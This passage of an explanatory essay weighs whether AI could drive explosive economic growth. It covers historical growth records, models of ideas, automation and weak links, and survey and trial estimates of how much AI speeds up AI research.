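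Christiano objects that anyone can fit a bumpy record by joining separate curves, because each new curve adds numbers to adjust. He also argues that growth rose fairly continuously after 1500, when the data are best. Garfinkel replies that a change of phase spread over several centuries would look the same. He adds that potatoes and maize from the Americas boosted the Old World's population after 1500, and that this boost may not reflect a longer-term trend.

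Roodman's main criticism is that Garfinkel often tests whether B equals 1, meaning that the growth rate rises in full proportion to the size of the economy. Any B above zero eventually leads to an explosion, so rejecting a B of 1 does not rule one out. Garfinkel accepted this point. Roodman in turn accepted that growth may have sped up in separate episodes, and that those episodes may all be in the past.

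Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argues in *A note on historical economic growth* that the forecast does not depend on who wins this debate. Even if history consists of separate growth modes, he points out, a new and faster mode could begin. He considers Hanson's projection broadly similar to Roodman's, since both put a dramatic acceleration in this century, though Hanson's allows a longer wait before growth reaches its limits. Karnofsky admits that there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a regular pattern, and that his case would be somewhat weaker without continuous acceleration. But he uses the long record largely to answer people who say that steady growth is normal and that anyone predicting an explosion needs extraordinary evidence, and either account of history is enough for that.

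Garfinkel partly agrees. He thinks that if growth has jumped twice, with farming and then with industry, a simple extrapolation suggests that at least one more jump is more likely than not. But this estimate isn't tied to any time period, and people who expect AI to transform the economy usually mean within the next few decades.

The estimated chance of another acceleration within a century depends on whether we measure past time in years or in doublings of output. Roodman's series contains one clear acceleration in the roughly 12,000 years since farming began. If we count in years, that suggests a chance of less than 1 percent. But output doubled only about fifteen times over that period, and at recent rates it would double about five times in a century, so counting in doublings gives a chance of nearly 30 percent. Christiano prefers doublings because he thinks the pace of change depends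 on how fast the economy is already growing. Both estimates rest on a single event, so we can't be very confident in either.

### Clancy's two tests of the precedent

Clancy accepts that growth accelerated in the past but thinks the usual comparison exaggerates what this implies for today. Growth in British GDP per head rose about fifteenfold, from 0.07 percent a year before 1652 to 1.02 percent after 1850, so people argue that we should be open to a tenfold rise now, from about 2 percent a year to 20 percent.

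Clancy's first reply is that single years of growth at ten times the long-run average were fairly common at the outset of the Industrial Revolution and are much rarer today. The average then was 0.07 percent, so people had often lived through years of 0.7 percent growth. Hardly anyone in a rich country has seen a year of 20 percent growth, which is ten times today's average.

This contrast arises largely because the early average was so close to zero. Suppose yearly growth follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so that about two thirds of years fall within 5 points of the average. With an average of 0.07 percent, growth would exceed 0.7 percent in about 45 percent of years. With an average of 2 percent and the same standard deviation, it would exceed 20 percent about once in 6,000 years.

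The early swings also had little to do with economic progress. Farming made up a large part of the economy, so output rose and fell with the harvest. If farming produced half of all output and the harvest fell by a fifth, GDP would drop 10 percent. A normal harvest the next year would raise GDP 11 percent, but only back to its earlier level. Someone who had seen many such recoveries still had no reason to expect income to grow 1 percent a year for generations.

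Clancy's second test measures the acceleration in standard deviations of yearly growth instead of as a ratio. The calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract the old average growth rate from the new one, which gives 0.95 percentage points.
2. Divide by the standard deviation of yearly growth in the earlier period.
3. Multiply by the standard deviation of yearly growth today, and add the result to today's average.

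Clancy finds that a jump equal to the Industrial Revolution's would bring growth in the most advanced economies to about 2.8 percent a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) use economic reasoning about AI and consider 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Growth could therefore exceed Clancy's figure without being explosive.

Volatility is a questionable unit for this purpose. If steadier weather had halved the variation in England's yearly growth, Clancy's method would double the equivalent jump today. Starting from 2 percent, growth would reach about 3.6 percent instead of 2.8, even though nothing about coal, steam or factories had changed. Errors in the reconstructed figures for medieval output can also distort the result by making growth look more or less volatile than it was.

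A defender of the precedent can also answer that swings from good and bad harvests cancel out, while a higher average growth rate compounds. An extra 0.95 percentage points a year for a century makes people about two and a half times richer. If growth feeds on itself, as it does in Hanson's and Roodman's models, a ratio is the more natural measure.

But the ratio has a serious weakness of its own, because it divides by a number close to zero. If English income in 1252 was 15 percent higher than historians estimate, growth over the next four centuries falls to 0.035 percent a year and the acceleration becomes 29-fold. If income was 15 percent lower, the acceleration is only about ninefold. The ratio also depends on the starting date. On the figures Crafts uses, Britain's total GDP grew only about three and a half times as fast in 1830–1856 as in 1700–1760.

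The same acceleration would raise growth today from 2 percent to just under 3 if measured in percentage points, close to Clancy's 2.8 percent, or to almost 30 percent if measured as a fifteenfold increase. Clancy gives good reason not to apply the fifteenfold increase to the present, but his 2.8 percent is no better founded as a forecast. Choosing between the measures requires a theory of why growth accelerated.

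### What the long record leaves open

In *Macrohistory in Six Facts* (November 2026), Halperin offers two possible starting assumptions, each based on a historical record. American GDP per person has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. Over a million years, however, the time world output takes to double has fallen from about 100,000 years to about 35. Halperin asks which record we should rely on but does not choose.

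The two records measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The steady 2 percent is growth in income per person in one leading country, while the accelerating series is total world output. A quantity growing 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years, but in Roodman's figures world output recently doubled in 19, partly because population grew and poorer countries were catching up. World output could therefore have accelerated for part of the modern era while growth per person in the leading economy stayed the same.

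Other curves also fit past growth and lead to different forecasts. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that total factor productivity has grown by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages, with occasional breaks at which the amounts change. If productivity starts at 100 and rises by 2 each year, it grows 2 percent in the first year but only 1 percent by the time it reaches 200. Without another break, the percentage growth rate would keep falling.

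Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* includes a defence of the precedent that doesn't depend on choosing a growth curve. It is an argument from ignorance: growth has risen a great deal over history and nobody fully understands why, so we should give some probability to its rising again. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who rules out explosive growth because the last century was steady. But it gives no particular probability or date, and it would have applied equally well in 1900, before a century without explosive growth.

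We cannot tell from a fitted curve whether the cause of past acceleration still operates. Davidson points out that the slowdown is unsurprising in models where new ideas become harder to find. In those models, growth accelerates when higher output leads to a larger population, which then produces more ideas. The link between output and population has weakened, since people in most of the world now have fewer children even as they grow richer. Roodman's equation has only one variable, total output, so it still predicts acceleration despite this change. For the same reason, we cannot use it to determine whether AI systems could do the work of the researchers that a growing population would once have supplied.

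## Growth models of the Industrial Revolution and of AI

Economists use growth models to identify possible causes of past acceleration, which they can look for in the present. In the most common account, a growing population produced more and more ideas, until families in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI could produce ideas in place of a growing population, because firms can build more machines whenever they can pay for them, regardless of the birth rate.

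### Land, people and ideas

Before 1800 most people farmed, and the supply of land hardly grew. When farming methods improved, families ate better and more of their children survived, but the larger population had to live off the same land. The population grew until output per person fell back to the level that just sustained it. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson used the Black Death to estimate that a 10 percent improvement in technology eventually supports about 15 percent more people, who are no richer than before.

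Michael Kremer's 1993 model adds the effect of population on invention. A better plough is as useful to a thousand villages as to one. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large therefore improves its technology twice as fast. The better technology supports more people, so

growth rate of population = c × L

where L is the population and c is a constant. If a world of 100 million people grows 0.1 percent a year, a world of 200 million grows 0.2 percent. This is hyperbolic growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes Kremer's evidence for it: over the last million years, population growth was roughly proportional to the size of the population at the time. Much of that evidence is guesswork, as Garfinkel showed. The model also treats humanity as a single pool of inventors, so it gives no reason why growth took off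 in Britain and not in China, which had far more people.

### Why growth steadied

Eventually technology improved faster than the population could grow, and income per head rose. Once parents in industrial countries began to have fewer children, higher output no longer increased the number of inventors.

The economist Charles Jones described what happens next in a 1995 model. In his equation,

growth rate of technology = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

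A is the level of technology, L is now the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is above zero if ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The growth rate stays constant only if L^λ and A^β rise at the same pace, which means that

steady growth rate = λ × growth rate of researchers ÷ β

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, set λ at 1 and β at 3, based on earlier research into how fast ideas get harder to find. With these values, research effort must grow 3 percent a year to keep technology growing 1 percent a year. If research effort stopped growing, the growth rate would fall to an eighth of its old level by the time technology had doubled.

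On this account, American growth stayed near 2 percent for 150 years because the number of researchers kept rising, so the steady rate is not evidence that economies have a natural growth rate. The number of researchers cannot keep rising forever if populations stop growing. *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* (Rinehart 2024) cites Jones's warning that most growth models assume a constant or growing population, which may not last. If the world's population shrinks, living standards could stagnate. Without an acceleration from AI, growth may therefore slow rather than continue at 2 percent for another century.

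### How machines could restore the loop

If machines could do all the work of production, including building more machines, output could be used to add workers, much as food once supported extra people, but without the wait for children to grow up. If every £100 of machines produced £60 of output a year, their owners spent half of that on new machines, and 5 percent of machines wore out each year, the economy would grow 25 percent a year. This growth would be explosive but exponential, because nothing in the example makes the growth rate rise.

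The result depends on how much the machines produce relative to their cost. Jones and Tonetti's model starts with £40 of yearly output for every £100 of capital, and people spend a fifth of output on new capital. With the same 5 percent wear, capital grows only 3 percent a year. Replacing people with expensive machines would not raise that rate, but it would remove the diminishing returns that a fixed workforce causes, which limit how long capital can keep growing.

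AI could also do research. The number of effective researchers would then depend on how much computing power companies have and how efficiently their AI systems use it:

effective researchers = computing power × algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. If we put this feedback into Jones's equation, with A now standing for algorithmic efficiency and computing power held fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises over time if λ is larger than β, but it falls with Jones and Tonetti's values of λ = 1 and β = 3. Fully automated AI research would therefore accelerate only if good ideas were easier to find in AI than they have been in the economy as a whole.

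In a review of these models, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, but that automating research alone might not. A new idea raises output only when someone uses it, and if using it requires human workers, the number of workers still limits production. The conclusion may be surprising, since most of the debate about runaway AI concerns research.

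In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade by increasing research effort. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, and that the cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times faster than that. Once AI does as much of this work as people do, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has. Their argument doesn't require AI to improve itself, as long as companies keep adding chips and better algorithms. They expect less acceleration in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and particle physics, than in mathematics.

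### From land to labour

*Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay built on the work of Bouscasse and colleagues, suggests that AI might free today's economy from its dependence on labour, much as steam and coal may have freed Britain's from land. In its account, scarce land held back towns and early industry until steam power let people replace land with coal. The essay cites nearly flat land rents after 1750 as evidence of this change.

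The essay compares the years before 1800 to the period from 1970 to 2022. Software companies grew quickly during those decades, but the economy as a whole still depended on people. If AI companies and their suppliers needed very few workers and AI services made up most of the economy, population size would no longer limit output.

The argument can therefore be tested without predicting what AI will be able to do. Researchers could measure what share of AI spending ends up as wages anywhere in the supply chain, including chip design, chip factories, data-centre construction and power generation. Suppose customers pay an AI developer $100. The developer pays $25 to its own staff and $60 for computing power. The computing company pays $10 of that to its staff and $45 for chips, buildings and electricity, whose suppliers pay $20 in wages. The developer's own labour share is 25 percent, but the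 labour share of the whole chain is 55 percent. A steady fall in the whole chain's share would suggest that AI was becoming independent of human work. According to the essay, nobody has yet made a serious estimate of that share.

The parallel has several weak points. The essay acknowledges that labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s, and that labour has far more varied uses than farmland. As people get richer, they also spend more on services such as health care, which may keep needing workers.

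British growth was also slower than the word "explosive" suggests. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that land lost a little under half of its importance to production in about a century. If AI reduced the importance of labour at that pace, people would remain essential to production for generations. The essay does not claim any particular speed, so the history supports its mechanism but does not show how soon the change would come.

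### The compounding condition

Cunningham and colleagues give a general condition for AI progress to keep speeding up without more people or computing power. They write A for algorithmic efficiency and Ȧ for the amount that researchers add to it each year. The question is how much Ȧ rises when A rises by 1 percent. This is the total elasticity, E:

E = percentage change in Ȧ ÷ percentage change in A

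- If E is below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency improves, and progress fizzles out.
- If E equals 1, the growth rate stays the same, and progress is exponential.
- If E is above 1, the growth rate rises, and progress accelerates.

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is Ȧ divided by A. If A and Ȧ both double, their ratio does not change. In general, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(E−1). The table shows three cases in which efficiency starts out growing 10 percent a year, compounded continuously.

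| Total elasticity | Effect of each doubling on the growth rate | Years for first doubling | Growth rate after ten doublings | Years for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | × 0.87 | 7.4 | 2.5% | 150 |
| 1 | × 1 | 6.9 | 10% | 69 |
| 1.2 | × 1.15 | 6.5 | 40% | 38 |

With an elasticity of 1.2, efficiency would become infinite in year 50. With 0.8, it would still improve about a thousandfold, but over 150 years.

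The total elasticity adds up the feedback loops. In the simplest version there are two. Existing algorithms affect how hard the next improvement is to find, and better algorithms also make AI systems more capable, which helps them find improvements. To get the strength of the second loop, we multiply the elasticities of its steps:

E = direct effect of A on Ȧ + (effect of A on capabilities × effect of capabilities on Ȧ)

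Suppose the direct effect is 0.3, a 1 percent gain in efficiency makes AI 2 percent more capable on some scale, and a 1 percent gain in capability raises the flow of new improvements by 0.25 percent. E is then 0.3 + 2 × 0.25, or 0.8. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and the 0.25 rises to 0.45, E becomes 1.2. A moderate increase in how much AI helps with research can therefore turn fading progress into accelerating progress. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimate that the loops are still too weak to make progress accelerate but are getting stronger.

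Past growth rates can roughly indicate whether the loop would explode. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional rule that if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs that produced it, the loop should explode once AI does the research. In Jones's equation, this condition is λ > β. The rule assumes that AI researchers would face the same returns as the people they replace. It also counts computing power as an input, but companies cannot copy chips as they can software.

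### Weak links

The main argument against an explosion is that the tasks AI cannot do will limit growth. Suppose a worker makes a chair in two steps, each of which takes half an hour. A machine then makes the first step instant. The worker can now spend the whole hour on the second step, but output only doubles, from one chair an hour to two, and improving the machine further would not raise it.

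Economists call such steps weak links. One version of the idea is named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Kremer, whose population model implies hyperbolic growth, also wrote the best-known paper on this version.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled AI's effect on economic growth in a 2017 paper. They showed that bottlenecks could limit the effect of automation on growth, but that growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research. Which outcome the model predicts depends on whether any essential tasks still require people.

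Jones and Tonetti calculate how much GDP would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

new GDP ÷ old GDP = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the automated tasks' share of GDP. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. They use 0.3, which means tasks are poor substitutes. This table applies their formula to three values of s and three values of σ.

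| Share of GDP made infinitely productive | GDP multiplied by, if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly today's software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (all cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Infinitely good software would hardly affect GDP. Even infinitely productive cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3. For larger shares of the economy, the choice between a σ of 0.3 and 0.75 affects the results more than almost anything we might learn about AI.

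The formula also holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, so it leaves out what the chair-maker did with the freed half hour. If cognitive work worth a third of GDP no longer needed any resources, and all the freed resources were as useful in other work, the remaining tasks would produce 50 percent more, and GDP would rise by 78 percent instead of 19. The true figure would probably lie between the two, since an accountant cannot quickly become an electrician.

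Weak links also limit what the supply-chain test in the land-to-labour argument can show. The 95 percent row shows that people who do only 5 percent of the work, by value, can still limit GDP to 3.6 times its old level if machines cannot replace them. Unless machines can also do that remaining work, a low labour share is not strong evidence that the economy no longer depends on labour.

### How weak links slow the acceleration

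Jones and Tonetti also used their approach to explain past American growth. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. Automating a task therefore helps mainly because a fast-improving machine replaces a slowly improving person. If private businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of their growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have occurred, even though existing machines kept improving.

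Their evidence on which tasks businesses automated is thin. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years, a step they call "heroic". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the yearly advantage of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

They then simulated the future in a model where automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. When AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per head in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth. When machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This faster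 simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual American rate, so it is better read as a thought experiment than a forecast.

Even the slow case is less reassuring than it looks. Like the compounding condition, the model has a threshold of 1, above which growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti put the strength of the feedback at 0.95 in the slow case. Below the threshold,

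long-run growth rate = strength ÷ (1 − strength) × population growth

With population growing 1 percent a year, a feedback strength of 0.95 eventually gives growth of 19 percent a year, though the economy takes more than a century to reach that rate. A strength of 0.90 eventually gives 9 percent. Nobody can measure the feedback precisely enough to distinguish 0.95 from 1, so the model is much more informative about the next few decades than about the eventual growth rate.

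Jones (2026) makes the case for a slow acceleration to a wider audience in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, published in the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He thinks growth could well speed up, but only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. People now have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, yet they are not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate. The journal's managing editor, who writes the blog Conversable Economist, concludes from the article that the effect on growth will be "modest for a decade or two". In his own summary, Jones gives no such period and writes that AI will likely be the most transformative technology of the modern era.

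Critics mostly accept the logic of weak links but dispute how long they will last. If machines took over nine of ten equal steps in making a chair, output would rise tenfold, and with 99 of 100 steps it would rise a hundredfold. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few steps, so the timing of rapid growth depends on when that happens. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040 because it expects automation to happen sooner than Jones assumes. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also attributes the disagreement between the two camps largely to weak links. Economists who calibrate their models on 70 years of automation have little information about AI systems that can learn many new tasks at once, but the optimists have no historical example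 of an economy's last few tasks being automated quickly.

Rinehart objects that explosive growth would require businesses and consumers to adapt instantly and data centres to get permits immediately. This overstates the requirement. Delays slow growth, but even at 20 percent a year, output takes nearly four years to double, which leaves some time to adapt. Rinehart is right, though, that the models usually omit such delays, and British and American factories took decades to reorganise around new sources of power.

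### Bottlenecks inside AI research

Weak links could also stop AI research from accelerating. AI systems might write code and analyse results well but still need people to judge which questions are worth pursuing. Researchers also test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If AI produces a hundred times as many ideas but a company has enough computing power to test only twice as many, progress may only double.

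Some parts of AI development will probably improve faster than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause temporary growth spurts. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Progress is rapid at first, but even if that process eventually needs no computing power, the total needed only halves. A process can also be near its limit already. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's maximum speed can get at most twice as fast.

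Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they are any use. In an extreme model that Cunningham and colleagues consider,

capabilities = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100 and A is 50, doubling A doubles capabilities. Any further improvement in A does nothing until the company buys more chips. There is some evidence that recent algorithmic progress has helped large training runs much more than small ones. But this may be because companies expected to have more chips each year and looked for methods that would suit them. If chips became scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well without them.

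### Narrow and broad acceleration

AI could get better at improving AI without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues call this narrow acceleration. Broad acceleration would extend to the abilities that matter for the rest of the economy.

Training that depends on automatic checks would improve AI research, programming and mathematics sooner than most other work. A computer can measure whether a change makes a program run faster, so an AI system can try thousands of changes and keep the best. Nobody can score a business negotiation or a nurse's care of a confused patient so quickly.

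Cunningham and colleagues add a term to the compounding condition to test whether broad abilities accelerate. The term measures how the benefit of better algorithms for these abilities changes as the algorithms improve. Suppose E is 1.2, so algorithms improve at an accelerating rate, but each 1 percent gain in efficiency makes the benefit to broad abilities 0.3 percent weaker. The total for broad abilities is then 1.2 − 0.3, or 0.9, so they would keep improving, but ever more slowly, while AI research sped up.

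Britain's cotton industry grew very fast while most of the economy changed little, which makes it a partial precedent for acceleration limited to AI research. But better looms did not help anyone to farm or build, whereas an advance in AI research might be useful in other kinds of work. For instance, a system trying only to improve its benchmark scores could discover how to learn a new job from a few examples, and the acceleration could then quickly spread to many other industries.

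The choice of measure can make an acceleration look broader than it is. Ord gives the example of the average time an AI system works before making a mistake, which would become infinite if the system did one kind of task perfectly, even if it could do nothing else. The choice of measure can also change the apparent shape of progress. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

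### Feedback through the economy

The models of AI research in the previous two sections mostly hold computing power fixed. In practice, more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips to make AI still more capable. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can work inside a single company well before AI affects GDP. It could relieve some bottlenecks, including the shortage of chips for experiments.

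*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with feedback between different kinds of research. For instance, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can help researchers improve software. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Fields in which progress would fade alone can accelerate together. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software raises the flow of new software ideas by 0.7 percent and the flow of new chip ideas by 0.4 percent, while a 1 percent improvement in chips raises the flow of chip ideas by 0.7 percent and software ideas by 0.4 percent. Each field's own elasticity is 0.7, below the threshold of 1 needed for acceleration. But if both fields improve by 1 percent, the flow of ideas in each rises by 0.7 + 0.4,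 or 1.1 percent, which is above the threshold. With more fields, growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the table of all these effects, a single number for their combined strength, exceeds 1.

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and output reaches infinity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's fastest simulation takes about 40 years to reach the same point. The gap largely reflects a disagreement about whether to project from trends in AI progress, as Davidson and colleagues do, or from the history of the computer industry, as Jones and Tonetti do.

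The economic loop also depends on physical construction and public consent, because a company that can buy more chips but has nowhere to run them gains little from its extra revenue. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### What an explosion could look like

Many of these models treat improvement as continuous, but AI improves in rounds. Researchers train a system, use it to develop the next one and train again. Ord calls the length of each round the generation time, and shows that it determines whether capabilities could reach infinity in a finite time.

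He illustrates this with a model from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Now suppose that every round takes at least six months, because companies need that long to make new chips. The first three doublings still take three and a half years, but each later one takes six months. From then on, computer speed grows exponentially rather than becoming infinite in year 4. By year 10, computers are about 65,000 times faster than at the start.

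If the generation time, the length of each round, has a minimum, growth cannot become infinite in finite time, however large the improvement per round. If the rounds can shrink towards zero fast enough, even a fixed gain per round is enough to produce infinite growth in finite time. Ord thinks a minimum is very likely. Changing the software around a model can take seconds, but training a new model takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades.

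Growth can be faster than exponential without being hyperbolic. If AI improves by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, and the pattern continues, its growth rate keeps rising but its level never reaches infinity. In Jones's equation and others of the same form, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord argues that this result comes from the form of the equation and that the world need not behave that way.

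In a sequence he considers plausible, AI progress starts out exponential, at the speed of human research, then accelerates as AI takes over the work and each round of research gets shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and it finally levels off as AI approaches some limit. The first three stages resemble the usual picture of industrialisation, in which slow growth sped up and then settled at a higher rate. People who expect acceleration and people who expect growth to settle could both be right, but about different periods.

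Ord's analysis also makes the compounding condition harder to use as a warning. An elasticity above 1 today is evidence that progress will accelerate, but it could fall below 1 next year, and an elasticity below 1 could rise. He suggests that AI companies should also report their generation times, which show how much faster the loop could still run. Progress could also speed up dangerously without the more exotic kinds of growth. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

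## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated that this feedback was too weak to keep progress accelerating without more researchers or computing power. In November METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both findings can be right, because feedback can speed up progress without being strong enough to keep it accelerating by itself.

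### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues rearranged the compounding condition from the previous section so that they could fill it in with existing data:

loop strength = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency

The threshold is still 1. Capability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' results on many benchmarks into a single scale. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive Anthropic models.

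The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, so training a model to a given ability takes about a third of the computing power it took a year earlier. Research staff and the computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, which makes the return about 1.

Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's capability score, and multiplying it by 2.7 adds about 6.5.

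Nobody has measured the remaining number, how much research effort rises when models gain one point. With the other two numbers at 1 and 6.5, the loop reaches the threshold if each point makes research about 15 percent more productive (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is at most about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff have since reported getting four times as much done with AI. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which gives a loop strength of 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6.

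On these figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency makes AI 4.5 points more capable, which raises research effort by about 47 percent. But further improvements are harder to find, so effort would have to double to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

A strength of 0.6 is still a lot of feedback. Suppose a company hires enough researchers to eventually make its algorithms 1 percent more efficient. The resulting better AI adds another 0.6 percent, which leads to a further 0.36 percent, and so on, for a total of 2.5 percent. In the earlier steam example, feedback increased the original improvement by only a twentieth.

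The 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose AI doubled researchers' output over the first 12 of the 16 points and doubled it again over the last four. The gain would then have been 6 percent per point at first and 19 percent recently. In that case the loop would already be above the threshold, even though the average is below it.

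### How fast algorithms improve

Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use for training, so outsiders estimate how fast algorithms improve. The threefold yearly improvement in the calibration comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for all stages of training combined. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest.

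The choice among these estimates can reverse the conclusion. This table changes only the growth of algorithmic efficiency and keeps the calibration's other inputs:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain per point needed | Loop strength if the gain is 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% | 0.2 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% | 0.7 |
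| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

The growth rate of research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now more than tripling each year, the return to research is below 1 unless algorithms are also improving faster.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the 6.5 the best-measured input, but it comes from the effect of adding computing power. They assume better algorithms raise capability in the same way. Gundlach's results cast doubt on this assumption, because algorithms that help most in large training runs may add little when computing power stops growing.

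Algorithms improve far faster than steam engines did, whose fuel efficiency rose 1.6 percent a year, but AI companies have also increased their research effort very quickly. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues compared progress with research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. They found that research productivity, meaning progress per researcher, had fallen sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady rate only because the industry kept adding researchers.

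AI shows the same pattern, since a return of 1 means that research effort must triple every year for efficiency to keep tripling. This is still much better than the return of one third implied by the values Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. With a return of one third, each point of capability would have to make research 46 percent more productive.

### Speed-ups that researchers report

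The fourfold speed-up comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

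METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers between February and April 2026, who estimated the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. If AI had only doubled research output over the same 16 points, output would have grown 4.4 percent per point and the loop strength would be about 0.3.

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection of the tasks. They took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current AI, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to distrust surveys. METR (2026) also found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because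 of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

Repeating the trial has become harder. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), developers left some tasks out of the study because they expected AI to speed them up, which makes AI look less useful than it is. Many developers also run several AI agents at once. If three agents each spend two hours on a different task, the developer finishes three tasks in two hours, but a study that times each task separately records two hours for each. METR is changing the study's design and considering other methods, such as automated analysis of coding agents' records.

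Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day into the company's software as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Engineers also do more than write code. If coding took half of an engineer's week and AI made it eight times faster, the engineer would finish the same work only 1.8 times as fast.

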